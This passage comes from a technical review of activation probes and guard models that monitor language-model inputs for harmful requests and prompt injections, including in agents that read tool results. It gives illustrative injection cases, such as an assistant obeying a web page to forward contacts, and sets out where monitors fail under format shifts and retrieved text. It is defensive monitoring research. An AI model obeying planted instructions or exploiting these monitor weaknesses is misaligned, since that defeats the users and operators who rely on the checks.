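Most of the improvement came from the first change. On Llama, AUC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, while TPR at 1% FPR rose by 35.55%. The 35.55% is probably in percentage points, because the paper's "16.80%" gain on the log-scale measure is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15.

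The easier of the two test sets combines jailbreak attacks with harmless general conversations. The other, which is much harder, consists of conversations about biology, some of which violate policy. On Llama, the new method scored 96.00% on the easier set and 68.29% on the harder one, while a version of the rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected fell from 93.41% to 19.58%. Pooling that finds a request in a million tokens of code can therefore do badly when benign and harmful text share a subject. The harmful examples also differ between the two sets, so the benign conversations may not account for the whole drop.

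### Does the method require evidence from several regions?

He et al. say their method requires several regions of the text to support a harmful verdict. But their formula allows the eight highest-scoring windows to overlap. A new window starts at every token, so each token away from the ends of the text falls in 16 of them.

If one alarming word scores 40 and its neighbours score −1, each of the 16 windows that contain it averages (40 − 15)/16, or 1.56. The average of the top eight windows is then also 1.56, the same as the score of the single highest window. The gain over the original training is real, but the formula alone doesn't prevent one word from triggering the probe.

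Overlapping windows make short requests beside long pastes easier to detect. In the earlier example, where 20 request tokens scoring 4 each sit in the middle of a paste whose tokens score −1, five windows lie entirely inside the request, and the top eight average 3.84. If the eight windows could not overlap, at least five would contain no request tokens, and the probe would be much more likely to miss the request.

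He et al. also tested harmless uses of alarming terms. They took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model work each one into 12 innocent settings, including crossword clues, translations, email rewrites and code comments. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt was, and they kept the 448 rated clearly innocent. All the probes and a fine-tuned language-model classifier had lower AUCs on this test than on the main biological sets. The new method beat the original training by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, but ranked second among the methods on both.

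In one of these prompts, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. The original probe flagged it and the new one didn't. Most probes, including the new one, still flagged questions about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

The researchers report that the method also does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. It would probably do worse on a pasted malware report or virology paper too. Alarming language runs throughout such a document, so many windows would score high, even if the rule required those windows to be far apart.

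### The same words as a request and as a quotation

To handle pasted text well, a probe has to respond to what the user wants done with the text. The table gives reasonable verdicts for two pieces of text and three tasks.

| Task | A threat to burn down a house | Instructions for making a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Write it or improve it | Harmful | Harmful |
| Translate it | Usually benign, since the reader may be the person threatened | Disputed |
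| Decide whether it breaks a forum's rules | Benign | Benign |

Translation is the hard case because the output can be as useful to an attacker as the original. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) argues that a conscientious person who came across such material while translating would stop and report it, and it counts a model that carries on and produces harmful output as a safety failure. By that standard, a probe should flag a request to translate the bomb instructions even though translation is a harmless task. The same argument doesn't apply to moderation decisions, which only require the model to output a label.

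Schwarz gives further examples of legitimate work on harmful instructions, including testing a model's defences and preparing training data for moderation. His paired requests come closest to measuring the difference between asking for harmful material and analysing it. His probes ranked most pairs correctly, but scores overlapped across pairs, so a legitimate request about a very alarming subject could outscore a harmful request about a milder one. No single threshold would then classify both correctly.

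Neither He et al. nor Kramár et al. scored the same passage as a request, a translation and a moderation query, or compared the same text inside and outside a code block. He et al. did include translations among their innocent settings.

With causal attention, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. If the user writes "Does this message break our rules?" and then pastes the threat, the activations on the threat can reflect that it is a quotation. If the question comes after the threat, those activations are the same as if the user had sent the threat alone. A probe that takes the highest token or window score would then score the moderator's message at least as high as the bare threat, however reassuring the later text is, setting aside windows that straddle the end of the threat.

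The same property lets a maximum detect a harmful request at the start of a long paste. A probe that is applied at the end of the input, or that learns to weight later tokens, could respond to the moderator's question. However, the Gemini results show that learned weights can fail on very long text.

The order of the request and the pasted file matters for code as well. Suppose one user asks the model to fix a buffer overflow in a file, and another asks for a working exploit. If the request comes after the file, the request's activations can reflect both the task and the particular flaw. If the request comes first, the words "write an exploit for this" get the same activations whether the file that follows is a student's exercise or the control software for a water plant.

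## Tool results and retrieved text in agents

An agent is a language model that calls software tools and continues from the text they return. Tool output can be as long and varied as a pasted document, but the user did not choose it and may never see it. Anyone who can edit a web page or send an email may be able to put text into the model's input this way.

### One run and its authors

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an office assistant, "Check whether our supplier has changed its delivery terms, and email Priya a summary." The assistant has one tool that fetches web pages and another that sends email. The software describes both in *tool schemas*, structured text that gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The table shows the steps of the run up to the second tool call.

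| Text, in order | Who wrote it | What a probe reading at its end can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator | The operator's instructions |
| Tool schemas | Developer | The instructions and the available tools |
| Request | User | What the user wants, given the text above |
| First tool call, which fetches the page | Model | The request and the model's first step |
| Returned page | The supplier, or anyone who can edit the page | Everything so far, including the page |
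| Second tool call, which emails Priya | Model | Everything so far, and the action about to happen |

Because of causal attention, a retrieved page can't affect a probe score read at the end of the user's request if the page comes after it. This keeps the page from distorting the score, but it also means the probe can't detect hostile instructions in the page. A probe read at the end of the page can detect them, but its score can also depend on the page's length, layout and subject.

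Chat template markup doesn't always separate text by different authors. When Fomin ran agent data through Llama 3.1's template, the template put the tool schemas inside the user's message, so a probe that averages over the user's turn would include the developer's text. His own probes read the end-of-turn marker. In a run that stops after a tool result, that marker closes the tool result rather than the user's message.

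Tool schemas may affect a probe before the agent has used any tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, less often when they had tools than in plain conversation, and less often still when they had to act through them. The models' activations began to change when they saw the tools, before any explicit instruction to call one. Since a probe at the end of the template may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, adding tools could lower its score for the same harmful request.

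### Three questions in one score

A high score on an agent run could mean that the user wants to cause harm, that outside text contains hostile instructions, or that the agent's next action is harmful, and each of these can occur without the others.

| Run | User wants harm | Outside text is hostile | Next action is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page is ordinary and the assistant emails Priya | No | No | No |
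| The page tells AI assistants to forward the user's contacts, and the assistant ignores it | No | Yes | No |
| The page is the same, and the assistant obeys it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user wants a stranger's address in order to threaten her, and the assistant looks it up | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user asks for the same address, and the assistant refuses | Yes | No | No |
| The page is ordinary, but the assistant emails confidential prices to the supplier | No | No | Yes |

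The right response differs too. An operator might refuse a harmful request, discard a hostile page and continue the user's task, or block a harmful tool call. A single score above a threshold doesn't show which response is right, and an operator who suspends accounts based on it would sometimes suspend the victim of an attack.

Training labels often combine the three. David and colleagues say their probe targets malicious user intent, but their malicious examples include indirect prompt injections, where the hostile text comes from a third party and the user may be innocent. Fomin also gives harmful requests and injected tool results the same label.

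*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a harmfulness probe trained on 8,797 chat examples. A harmful question is labelled harmful when it appears alone or with a helpful answer, but harmless when a refusal follows it. The probe is therefore trained to classify the content of the exchange so far, not the user's aim, and that content can change at every step of an agent run. It classified 91.12% of test examples correctly, but those examples came from the same chat data, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on agent runs.

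A brief search found no published error rates for a chat-trained harm probe on matched harmful and benign agent runs. In the closest result, McKenzie and colleagues' probe for a related concept, high stakes, missed many cases in conversations with tool use.

Even a perfect measure of the user's intent would miss some harmful actions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) collects 117 altered instructions that led computer-operating agents running Claude 4.5 Haiku or Claude 4.5 Opus to act unsafely. The original version of each task had caused no harm, and human annotators confirmed the unsafe outcomes.

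An experimenter can isolate the effect of the user's aim by holding the outside text fixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gives an agent the same web address with either a harmful task or a request to summarise the page. It scores the model's responses, but the same pairs of requests could be used with a probe. Taking the probe's score at the end of the request and at the end of the returned page would show how much of the difference between the two requests remains after the model has read the page.

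### Fomin's agent data

Fomin's benchmark contains three datasets of hostile instructions in outside text. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each dataset that his probes classified correctly, at a threshold of 0.5, when that dataset was left out of training (LODO).

| Dataset | Where the hostile text is | Malicious examples | Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 | Llama-3.3-70B, last layer |
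|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Tool result | 100% | 98.9 | 28.7 | 64.8 |
| BIPIA | Email, code or table in the user's message | 95% | 63.1 | 59.5 | 42.1 |
| LLMail | Email that makes up the user's message | 100% | 71.4 | 54.2 | 61.5 |

The LLMail results at 70 billion parameters come from only 299 prompts. On InjecAgent, the best probe on Gemma-3-27B caught 100% of the attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

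A probe's accuracy can depend as much on the layer as on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on BIPIA was 7.4% at layer 19, 14.2% at layer 25 and 59.9% at layer 27. Since 95% of BIPIA is malicious, the probe missed most attacks at layers 19 and 25.

In all 1,054 InjecAgent examples, the user makes an innocent request (such as checking an order), the model calls a tool, and the tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. There are no benign examples with this structure, and none of the other datasets in the benchmark is a collection of tool runs. When Fomin leaves InjecAgent out of the training data, the probe therefore gets little or no training on tool results.

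A rule that flags every prompt ending in a tool result would score 100% on this dataset, and a rule that passes every such prompt would score 0%. Real probes covered that whole range, so we can't tell from the 98.9% whether the probe detects the attack or the tool-call format. Qwen's 0% is equally hard to interpret, because the probe might score attacked results higher than clean ones but still put them all below the threshold. Accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points when Fomin removed the directions that best identify a prompt's dataset, which is some evidence that format or other dataset-specific features matter.

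### What matched benign tool calls would reveal

A matched benign run would keep the system prompt, schemas, request and tool call, and delete only the attacker's instruction from the result. If Llama's probe flagged 2% of these benign runs and 98.9% of the attacked ones, it would be responding to the attack. If it flagged 97% of the benign runs and the AUC was near 0.5, it would be responding to the format and unable to detect the attack. If it flagged 97% but the AUC was high, the format would be raising the scores of both benign and attacked runs, which a separate threshold for tool runs could correct.

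The deletion also makes the tool result shorter, so a second control should replace the instruction with ordinary text of the same length. A third could insert a harmless instruction, such as one for resetting a laptop, to check that the probe doesn't flag every imperative sentence.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) builds matched data for harmful actions in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the harmful steps from synthetic tool runs, leaving the format, instructions and types of tool unchanged. The researchers also generated benign runs from scratch, which avoids any traces the editing might leave.

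One of Fomin's text-based comparisons shows how much matched examples can change a result. He prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as a security analyst and judge whether each input was an attack. The model caught 93.0% of indirect injections and flagged 18.9% of benign prompts overall, which suggests that it could partly distinguish the two. But it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA, so its high detection rate may largely come from flagging anything that looks like that dataset.

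The probe had a false positive rate of 6.8% across five collections of ordinary instructions and emails. It flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, and these made up more than 60% of its false positives. An assistant that reads its user's inbox would regularly receive similar text.

Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms, but at a high cost on agent data. The table gives results for the Llama-3.1-8B probe as percentages.

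| Benign prompts flagged | Agent attacks caught | Other indirect injections caught | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 99.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 3.0 | 87.9 | 60.4 | 63.9 |
| 0.4 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 45.8 |

Detection of agent attacks falls by 64 points between the last two rows, while detection of harmful requests falls by 18. The scores for agent attacks must therefore be tightly bunched. A shared format could cause this, but so could the similar content of the attacks.

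Fomin also ran two text guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, while flagging 3.0% of benign prompts. At the same false positive rate, the probe catches more injections and fewer harmful requests, so the better monitor depends on which of the two the operator wants to detect.

Fomin could not test the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent because their input formats cannot represent tool schemas. Prompt Guard 2 accepts only plain text, and Llama Guard 3 requires alternating user and assistant messages, with no place for a tool's reply. Rewriting the tool information as ordinary text could get around this limit. Fomin did that for a Llama judge, which caught 21.5% of the agent attacks with a simple prompt.

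### Subtracting the reading before the page

A probe can also compare the model's activations before and after it processes outside text. TaskTracker, a detector introduced by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) in *Get my drift?*, uses this comparison to detect instructions in the text, whether or not they are harmful. If a document tells the model to answer a harmless trivia question, that counts as an attack, because only the user and operator should give instructions.

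The method has three steps:

1. The model processes the user's task inside a fixed prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. The detector records the activation at the last token, x₁.
2. The model processes the task and the outside text inside the same prompt, and the detector records x₂.
3. A linear classifier scores the difference, x₂ − x₁.

With weights w, the score apart from the constant is

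w·(x₂ − x₁) = w·x₂ − w·x₁

Subtracting a harm probe's score without a retrieved page from its score with the page removes anything that adds the same amount to both. Suppose an operator's system prompt adds 2 to each score, a clean page adds 0.5 to the second, and a page with a planted instruction adds 3. The difference is 0.5 for the clean page and 3 for the page with the planted instruction, with or without the system prompt. In a real model, the system prompt's effect cancels only approximately, because the page can change how much the last token's activation reflects the system prompt.

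Subtracting the first reading doesn't remove the effect of the page's own format, because that reading was taken without the page. If a very long clean page raises the reading by 2.5, it scores close to the attacked page. The classifier has to learn from clean examples that length and layout don't matter, just as an ordinary probe does.

Abdelnabi and colleagues created more than 500,000 examples and tested six instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their training data combined a user's task with a paragraph from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. In the attacked version, the paragraph also contained an unrelated instruction at the beginning, middle or end. The instructions inserted in the training data were ordinary tasks and trivia questions, while the test set also included coding tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks.

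The linear probes had AUCs of at least 0.99 on all six models at the best layer tested. Later layers were not always better. On Llama-3-70B, AUC fell from 0.994 at layer 31 to 0.933 at the last layer.

They also ran a kind of control that InjecAgent lacks. Clean and attacked passages contained the same question, but in the clean version it was a natural part of the text, as when a writer asks a question and then answers it. On Phi-3 3.8B, AUC was 0.577 to 0.618 at the two earliest layers tested and 0.989 to 0.997 at the later ones. At the later layers, the probe was evidently responding to more than the question's topic.

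TaskTracker doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. A second version of the detector learns an embedding of each reading and measures the distance between the two embeddings. These distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction, so an operator would need another check on the agent's next action.

The wording of the user's task can still change the result. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for attacked text. When the task was to summarise real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions that no attacker planted, the average was 1.15. Adding an emphatic warning to ignore instructions in the conversation reduced it to 0.54. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector responds to instructions the model is likely to follow, though that is hard to reconcile with the similar distances for successful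 and failed attacks. They acknowledge that they don't know what the activations capture.

### How far TaskTracker generalises

Fomin objects that TaskTracker was trained and tested within the same datasets, even though it held out types of attack. This is partly right. The training and test sets both used SQuAD paragraphs and the same method of inserting instructions, so the tests don't show how the detector handles a different kind of document or attack. But the test set also included documents from HotPotQA, and harmful questions and jailbreaks from collections not used in training.

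A private set of about 13,000 examples is a better check. It includes documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, code, synthetic emails and tool use. The Phi-3 14B probe's AUC was 0.934 on this set, down from 0.996 on the original test. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, that drop would lower TPR at 1% FPR from about 92% to 42%. Retraining on similar data raised the AUC to 0.989.

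*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results on long documents. In its re-test, TaskTracker flagged 86% of clean documents from Musique and 71% from NarrativeQA, two long question-answering datasets. After an instruction was planted in each document, TaskTracker flagged 78% and 66%. A uniform rise in scores can't fully explain why it flagged clean documents more often than attacked ones at that threshold. A different threshold might do better, and an independent replication would be useful because Zou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

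An agent that makes several tool calls would need a reading before and after each result. This adds little computation because the first reading covers only the task and the model doesn't have to generate any text. In preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, single-layer probes did equally well without the fixed prompt, which could let the detector reuse activations from the agent's normal run.

### Reading the page alone

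PIShield, the detector that Zou and colleagues propose, gives a model only the tool result or retrieved text, as a user message under a generic one-line system prompt. A linear classifier then reads the model's activations at the text's last token. The operator's system prompt and the user's request therefore can't affect the score.

Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 that contained an inserted instruction. Across their test sets, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of attacked ones. It flagged 2% of the clean Musique documents and none from NarrativeQA. The training texts ran to 10,000 words, which may be why it handled long documents much better than TaskTracker. None of the layers they tested in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction tuning, worked well.

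Reading the page alone also leaves out information that the verdict may need. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page, PIShield has no access to that request. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag text with legitimate instructions. Their clean test sets consist largely of material for answering questions, so the 0.5% false positive rate may not hold for recipes, manuals or emails in which a manager assigns work.

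### Guard models that change their verdict

Retrieved text can also change a safety verdict when it contains no hostile instructions, though the evidence comes from text guard models, not probes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's request. Three Llama Guard models and two GPT-oss models judged each request alone and again with five related Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages over the five models.

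| Requests | Number | Verdicts that changed | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6,795 | 10.9% | 72% |
| Harmless | 1,569 | about 14% | 33% |

In both groups, most changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". This is usually an error for harmful requests, but it corrects a false alarm for harmless ones. The pattern resembles a constant shift in scores, which a score-based detector could partly correct with a new threshold. But a sizeable minority of changes went the other way, so the documents did not affect every request equally.

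The size of the effect varied between models. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of harmful requests, and about 90% of those changes were errors. A single document was enough for most of the changes, and randomly chosen documents also caused them, so neither length nor relevance is likely to be the main cause.

She et al. had guard models judge replies to harmful requests. Adding documents to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts, even though the reply was the same. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse.

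Two simple remedies had little effect. More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced the rate on requests for three of the five models, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

An operator could test how retrieved documents affect a harm probe by scoring each request with and without them. The operator can count changed verdicts without labels, but needs labels to tell whether a change corrected an error or introduced one. If the probe reads at the end of the request, the test is informative only when the documents come before the request.

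## Correcting for format at the time of reading

An operator can correct for surrounding text without collecting new training examples by changing the threshold, adjusting the activations before the probe scores them, or reading different tokens. Only some of these corrections require refitting the probe's weights on the old examples.

### A threshold for each format

The easiest correction is to set a separate threshold for each chat template, operator or product. The serving software already has this information for each request, so it only has to look up the threshold. This corrects for a format that shifts all scores by about the same amount, but not for one that makes the scores of harmful and harmless text harder to separate.

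Each format needs its own sample of benign requests, because the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of them. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

| Benign requests used to set the threshold | Likely range of the true false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.8–1.2% |

A large product might receive 10,000 requests in minutes, but a small operator with a new system prompt could wait weeks for them.

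The traffic doesn't need labels if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator can flag the top 1% of all traffic, and the false positive rate will be slightly under 1%. But if 5% of requests are harmful, and their scores average three standard deviations above the benign ones, flagging the top 1% of traffic would catch only about 20% of harmful requests. A threshold that flags 1% of benign requests would catch 74.9%.

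Published results on thresholds compare datasets, which differ in content as well as format. Fomin left each dataset out of training and then found the threshold that gave the highest F1 on it. The best threshold was 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset but 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so no single threshold suited all the datasets.

David and colleagues reset the threshold to a false positive rate of 1% on each of seven held-out datasets that contain both classes. Their single-position probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in ordinary cross-validation, but with the new thresholds it caught an average of only 38.9% on the held-out datasets. The rate was 93.5% on SafeGuard, 14.4% on Qualifire and 2.4% on BIPIA. Most of the loss on new data therefore arose because the probe separated malicious from benign prompts less well. A change of format alone may do less damage. A rough calculation suggested that a new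 threshold would repair nearly all the damage from Zahran and colleagues' change of date.

Agents are an obvious place to try separate thresholds. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, David and colleagues' linear probe flagged 99.6% of the held-out dataset APIGen-MT and 92.7% of xLAM, both of which contain only benign tool use. It also flagged all of InjecAgent, which contains only attacks. A higher threshold for tool runs would remove many of the false alarms, but none of these datasets mixes benign runs with attacks, so the results don't show how many attacks the probe would still catch.

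### Subtracting the average shift

Another correction moves the activation back to where it would have been in the training format:

x' = x − m(format) + m(training)

Here m(format) is the average activation on benign requests in the deployed format, and m(training) is the average on benign requests in the format used for training. Both averages use activations from the layer and position that the probe reads.

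Suppose activations have two numbers and the probe has weights w = (2, 1), bias b = −8 and a threshold of 0. In the training format, benign requests average (1, 2), which scores −4, and a typical harmful request is at (4, 3), which scores 3. A new template adds (−1, −3) to every activation. The benign average moves to (0, −1) and the harmful request to (3, 0), which scores −2, so the probe misses it. The correction gives

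(3, 0) − (0, −1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

and the score returns to 3.

For a linear probe with fixed weights, mean subtraction has the same effect as a new threshold. It changes every score in the format by the same amount, −w·(m(format) − m(training)), which is 5 in this example. Its advantage is that an average takes less data to estimate than the top 1% of scores. If benign scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both formats, and the training mean is well known, 100 requests would usually keep the true false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.7%. Setting the threshold directly takes about 1,000 requests to do as well. Mean subtraction also works with non-linear probes, where a shift in activations may not change every score by the same amount.

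Burns and colleagues used a related step in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and normalised the activations of the two groups separately, so that their truth probe couldn't just detect which answer the text contained. Both groups included true and false answers, so normalising them preserved the difference between true and false. Many harm datasets lack this balance. If all the harmful requests come from one source and all the benign ones from another, subtracting each source's mean also removes the average difference between harmful and benign requests.

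Mean subtraction can fail in two other ways, shown in the lower rows of this table.

| Situation | Benign average in the new format | Harmful request in the new format | Corrected activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template shifts all requests equally | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | (4, 3) | 3 |
| The benign traffic is mostly about security | (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (2, 3) | −1 |
| The template shifts harmful requests further | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | −1 |

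In the middle row, the template has the same effect as before, but the operator is a security firm. Its benign requests resemble harmful ones, which moves their average by (2, 0). Mean subtraction removes this topic shift along with the effect of the format, so the probe misses the harmful request. The operator can avoid this by running the same benign requests in both formats and averaging the change in each request's activation. Topic then cancels out, and the requests don't have to come from live traffic.

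In the last row, the format's effect depends on whether the request is harmful. The template adds (−1, −3) to benign activations but (−3, −3) to harmful ones, which reduces the gap between their scores from 7 to 3. A constant correction shifts both scores equally, so it can't restore the gap, however well the operator estimates the means.

In an extreme example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on simple factual statements had an AUC near 0 on negated versions of them at layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Centring, which subtracts a mean from all the negated statements, would not change that ranking. Changing the layer did help, because the same kind of probe worked on both forms in the middle layers.

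Better averages don't always correct for conversation format either. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested truth probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. They centred the activations separately for each topic within each format, which deals with the problem in the middle row of the table. Probes trained on short conversations that ended with a true or false statement still did poorly when more conversation followed the statement. They note that their method can't handle a single new input unless someone already knows which average to subtract.

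The chat template a server used is known, but whether pasted text is a log, a contract or code may have to be guessed. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with images. If software assigns each image to one cluster and subtracts that cluster's mean, a small change to an image near a cluster boundary can result in a very different correction.

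Other comparisons suggest that a shared shift can be large. *NEO* (2025) reports that, in image models, corruptions such as altered contrast move many images' embeddings in a common way, and that re-centring brings them much closer to their original directions. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) compared three base language models with their chat versions on 200 harmful requests. Even when both versions used the same template, the main direction of change had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction. Subtracting the average change on 200 benign requests raised the cosine to between 0.50 and 0.86.

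Some of Nakamura's increase comes from the method itself, because both directions now involve subtracting the chat model's average benign activations from its harmful ones. He also compared models rather than formats and did not test a harm probe, so his result supports mean subtraction only by analogy.

### Removing directions that encode format

Mean subtraction moves activations along the direction of the format shift but keeps the differences between requests. A more drastic correction deletes that direction altogether. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing along it, then

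x' = x − (u·x)u

After this step, no two activations differ along u, whether the difference came from format or from harm.

In the two-dimensional example, the format shift was (−1, −3), and the harmful request differed from the benign average by (3, 1). These vectors are not perpendicular, so deleting the format direction also reduces (3, 1) to (2.4, −0.8), and the gap in scores falls from 7 to 4. Refitting the weights would help, but the distance between the harmful request and the benign average is still only 80% of what it was. In general, deletion multiplies this distance by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the format direction and the harm direction. The distance is unchanged at 90° and halved at 30°.

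Fomin took activations from Llama-3.1-8B, deleted the 16 directions that best identify which dataset a prompt came from, and evaluated probes on held-out datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average over ten repeats. The directions that identify datasets must therefore contain information that the probes use to detect malicious prompts in new data.

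The effect on individual datasets was much larger. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, whose prompts are emails with planted instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks are in tool results. Format may have been lowering LLMail's scores and raising InjecAgent's. If the probe had learned to associate emails with the benign Enron dataset, it would score LLMail too low, and deleting the email direction would raise those scores. If InjecAgent shared features such as a system prompt with malicious training data, deletion would remove part of the reason the probe had flagged it.

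The net effect of deleting these directions is hard to predict because format and harm overlap, so each direction may contain a misleading cue, a useful one or both. LLMail and InjecAgent contain only malicious prompts, so the changes also don't show whether the probe became better or worse at separating attacks from benign text in the same format.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including deleting directions. Most of the others change how the probe is trained. The table shows the change in average accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points.

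| Fix | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 16 directions that identify datasets | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 |
| Balance the harmful and benign classes | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 to 0.0 |
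| Train against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Set 22 shortcut features of a sparse autoencoder to zero | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

None of the changes is large enough to matter much. Training against a dataset classifier also gave unstable results, with a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

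A gentler alternative subtracts only the part of an activation that can be predicted from measured surface features. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this method with probes that assess whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. It fits a linear map from seven features, including length and the number of digits, to the activations, and subtracts the map's prediction. But the map is fitted to the training data. If 100 extra words change the activation differently in deployment, the subtraction adds a new error. An operator would need to refit the map for each new kind of text.

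### Scoring only the request

The operator can also leave surrounding text out of the score. A pooled probe can pool only the tokens in the user's turn, or the server can run the request alone through the model a second time, in the wrapper used for the training examples.

| | Score only the user's tokens | Run the request again alone |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Other people's tokens from the pool | All effects of text outside the request |
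| What remains | The effect of earlier text on the user's tokens | Anything the software mistakes for part of the request |
| Extra computation | Almost none | A second pass over the request |
| What it loses | Evidence in tool results and other later text | All context, including context that changes the verdict |

In the router example, scoring only the user's tokens excludes the provider's two-page system prompt and the manual that the search tool returned, but the system prompt still affects the activations of the user's words through attention. The score also includes the 300-line configuration file, because the customer pasted it into the message. Role markers can't separate a request from pasted text in the same turn, so the software would need another way to find the boundary, such as a separate upload field.

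David and colleagues pooled three of their probes over the user's turn. On held-out datasets, with the threshold reset for each dataset, these probes caught between 40.6% and 46.3% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe that reads only the end-of-turn marker caught 38.9%. They did not compare this with pooling over the whole input, so the small improvement could come from reading more tokens rather than from excluding other text.

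Running the probe again on the request alone removes much more of the format's effect. If the wrapper and the request are the same, the score is the same whatever the operator's system prompt or the retrieved pages contain. For the router question, the second pass takes very little compute, since it covers about fifteen tokens and a little markup instead of several thousand tokens. The server can't reuse its stored results for those tokens, because they depend on the text that came before. If the user's own message is long, the second pass can take nearly as much compute as the first.

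Running the probe a second time on the request alone takes extra computation, but the loss of context is a bigger problem. The probe gives a question the same score whether a hospital pharmacist asks it or someone asks it on a crisis helpline, and follow-ups such as "now do it for the second one" become impossible to interpret. The second pass may be most useful as an additional score that shows how much the surrounding text changed the first.

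The nearest published method rewraps the text rather than isolating the request. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) converted conversations to plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", put the result inside one user message, and ran a GPT-4o model on it again. In their worked example, the conversion also drops the system message. Rewrapping gives all conversations the same outer format and keeps the earlier turns, but it requires a second pass over the whole conversation. The same experiment also added a question for the model, so they did not test rewrapping separately.

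### Reading after a fixed suffix

A fixed suffix is a short constant text that the server adds after the user's turn and removes before the model replies. The probe reads at the end of the suffix, so the words immediately before the reading position are the same in every request. Typing errors and other local details of the user's text are further from that position.

The server can do this without processing the conversation twice. While a model processes text, it stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for every token in each attention head that needs them. Later tokens use these vectors to draw information from earlier ones, and the stored collection is called the KV cache. David and colleagues use it as follows:

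1. The model processes the conversation up to the end of the user's turn and stores the cache.
2. The server marks this point and branches from it, which has the same effect as making a copy of the cache.
3. The model processes about 30 suffix tokens on the branch. These tokens can draw on the entire conversation through the stored keys and values.
4. The probe scores the activation at the last suffix token.
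5. The server discards the branch and returns to the marked point. The model then writes its reply as if the suffix had never been there.

David and colleagues put the suffix in a new system block after the user's message. In a test with 100 prompts, this roughly halved the effect of typing errors on the activation at the end of the suffix, compared with placing the suffix inside the message. They refitted the linear probe at the new position using the same training examples.

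| Condition on Llama-3.1-8B | End-of-turn marker | End of the fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR, clean messages | 97.4% | 99.26% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, typing errors near the end | 85.4% | 98.65% |
| Accuracy on held-out datasets | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| TPR at 1% FPR on held-out datasets with both classes | 38.9% | 47.2% |

In cross-validation (the first two rows), the suffix reduced the share of malicious prompts missed from 14.6% to 1.35% when messages contained typing errors. Training the original probe on messages with typing errors still left 6.2% missed.

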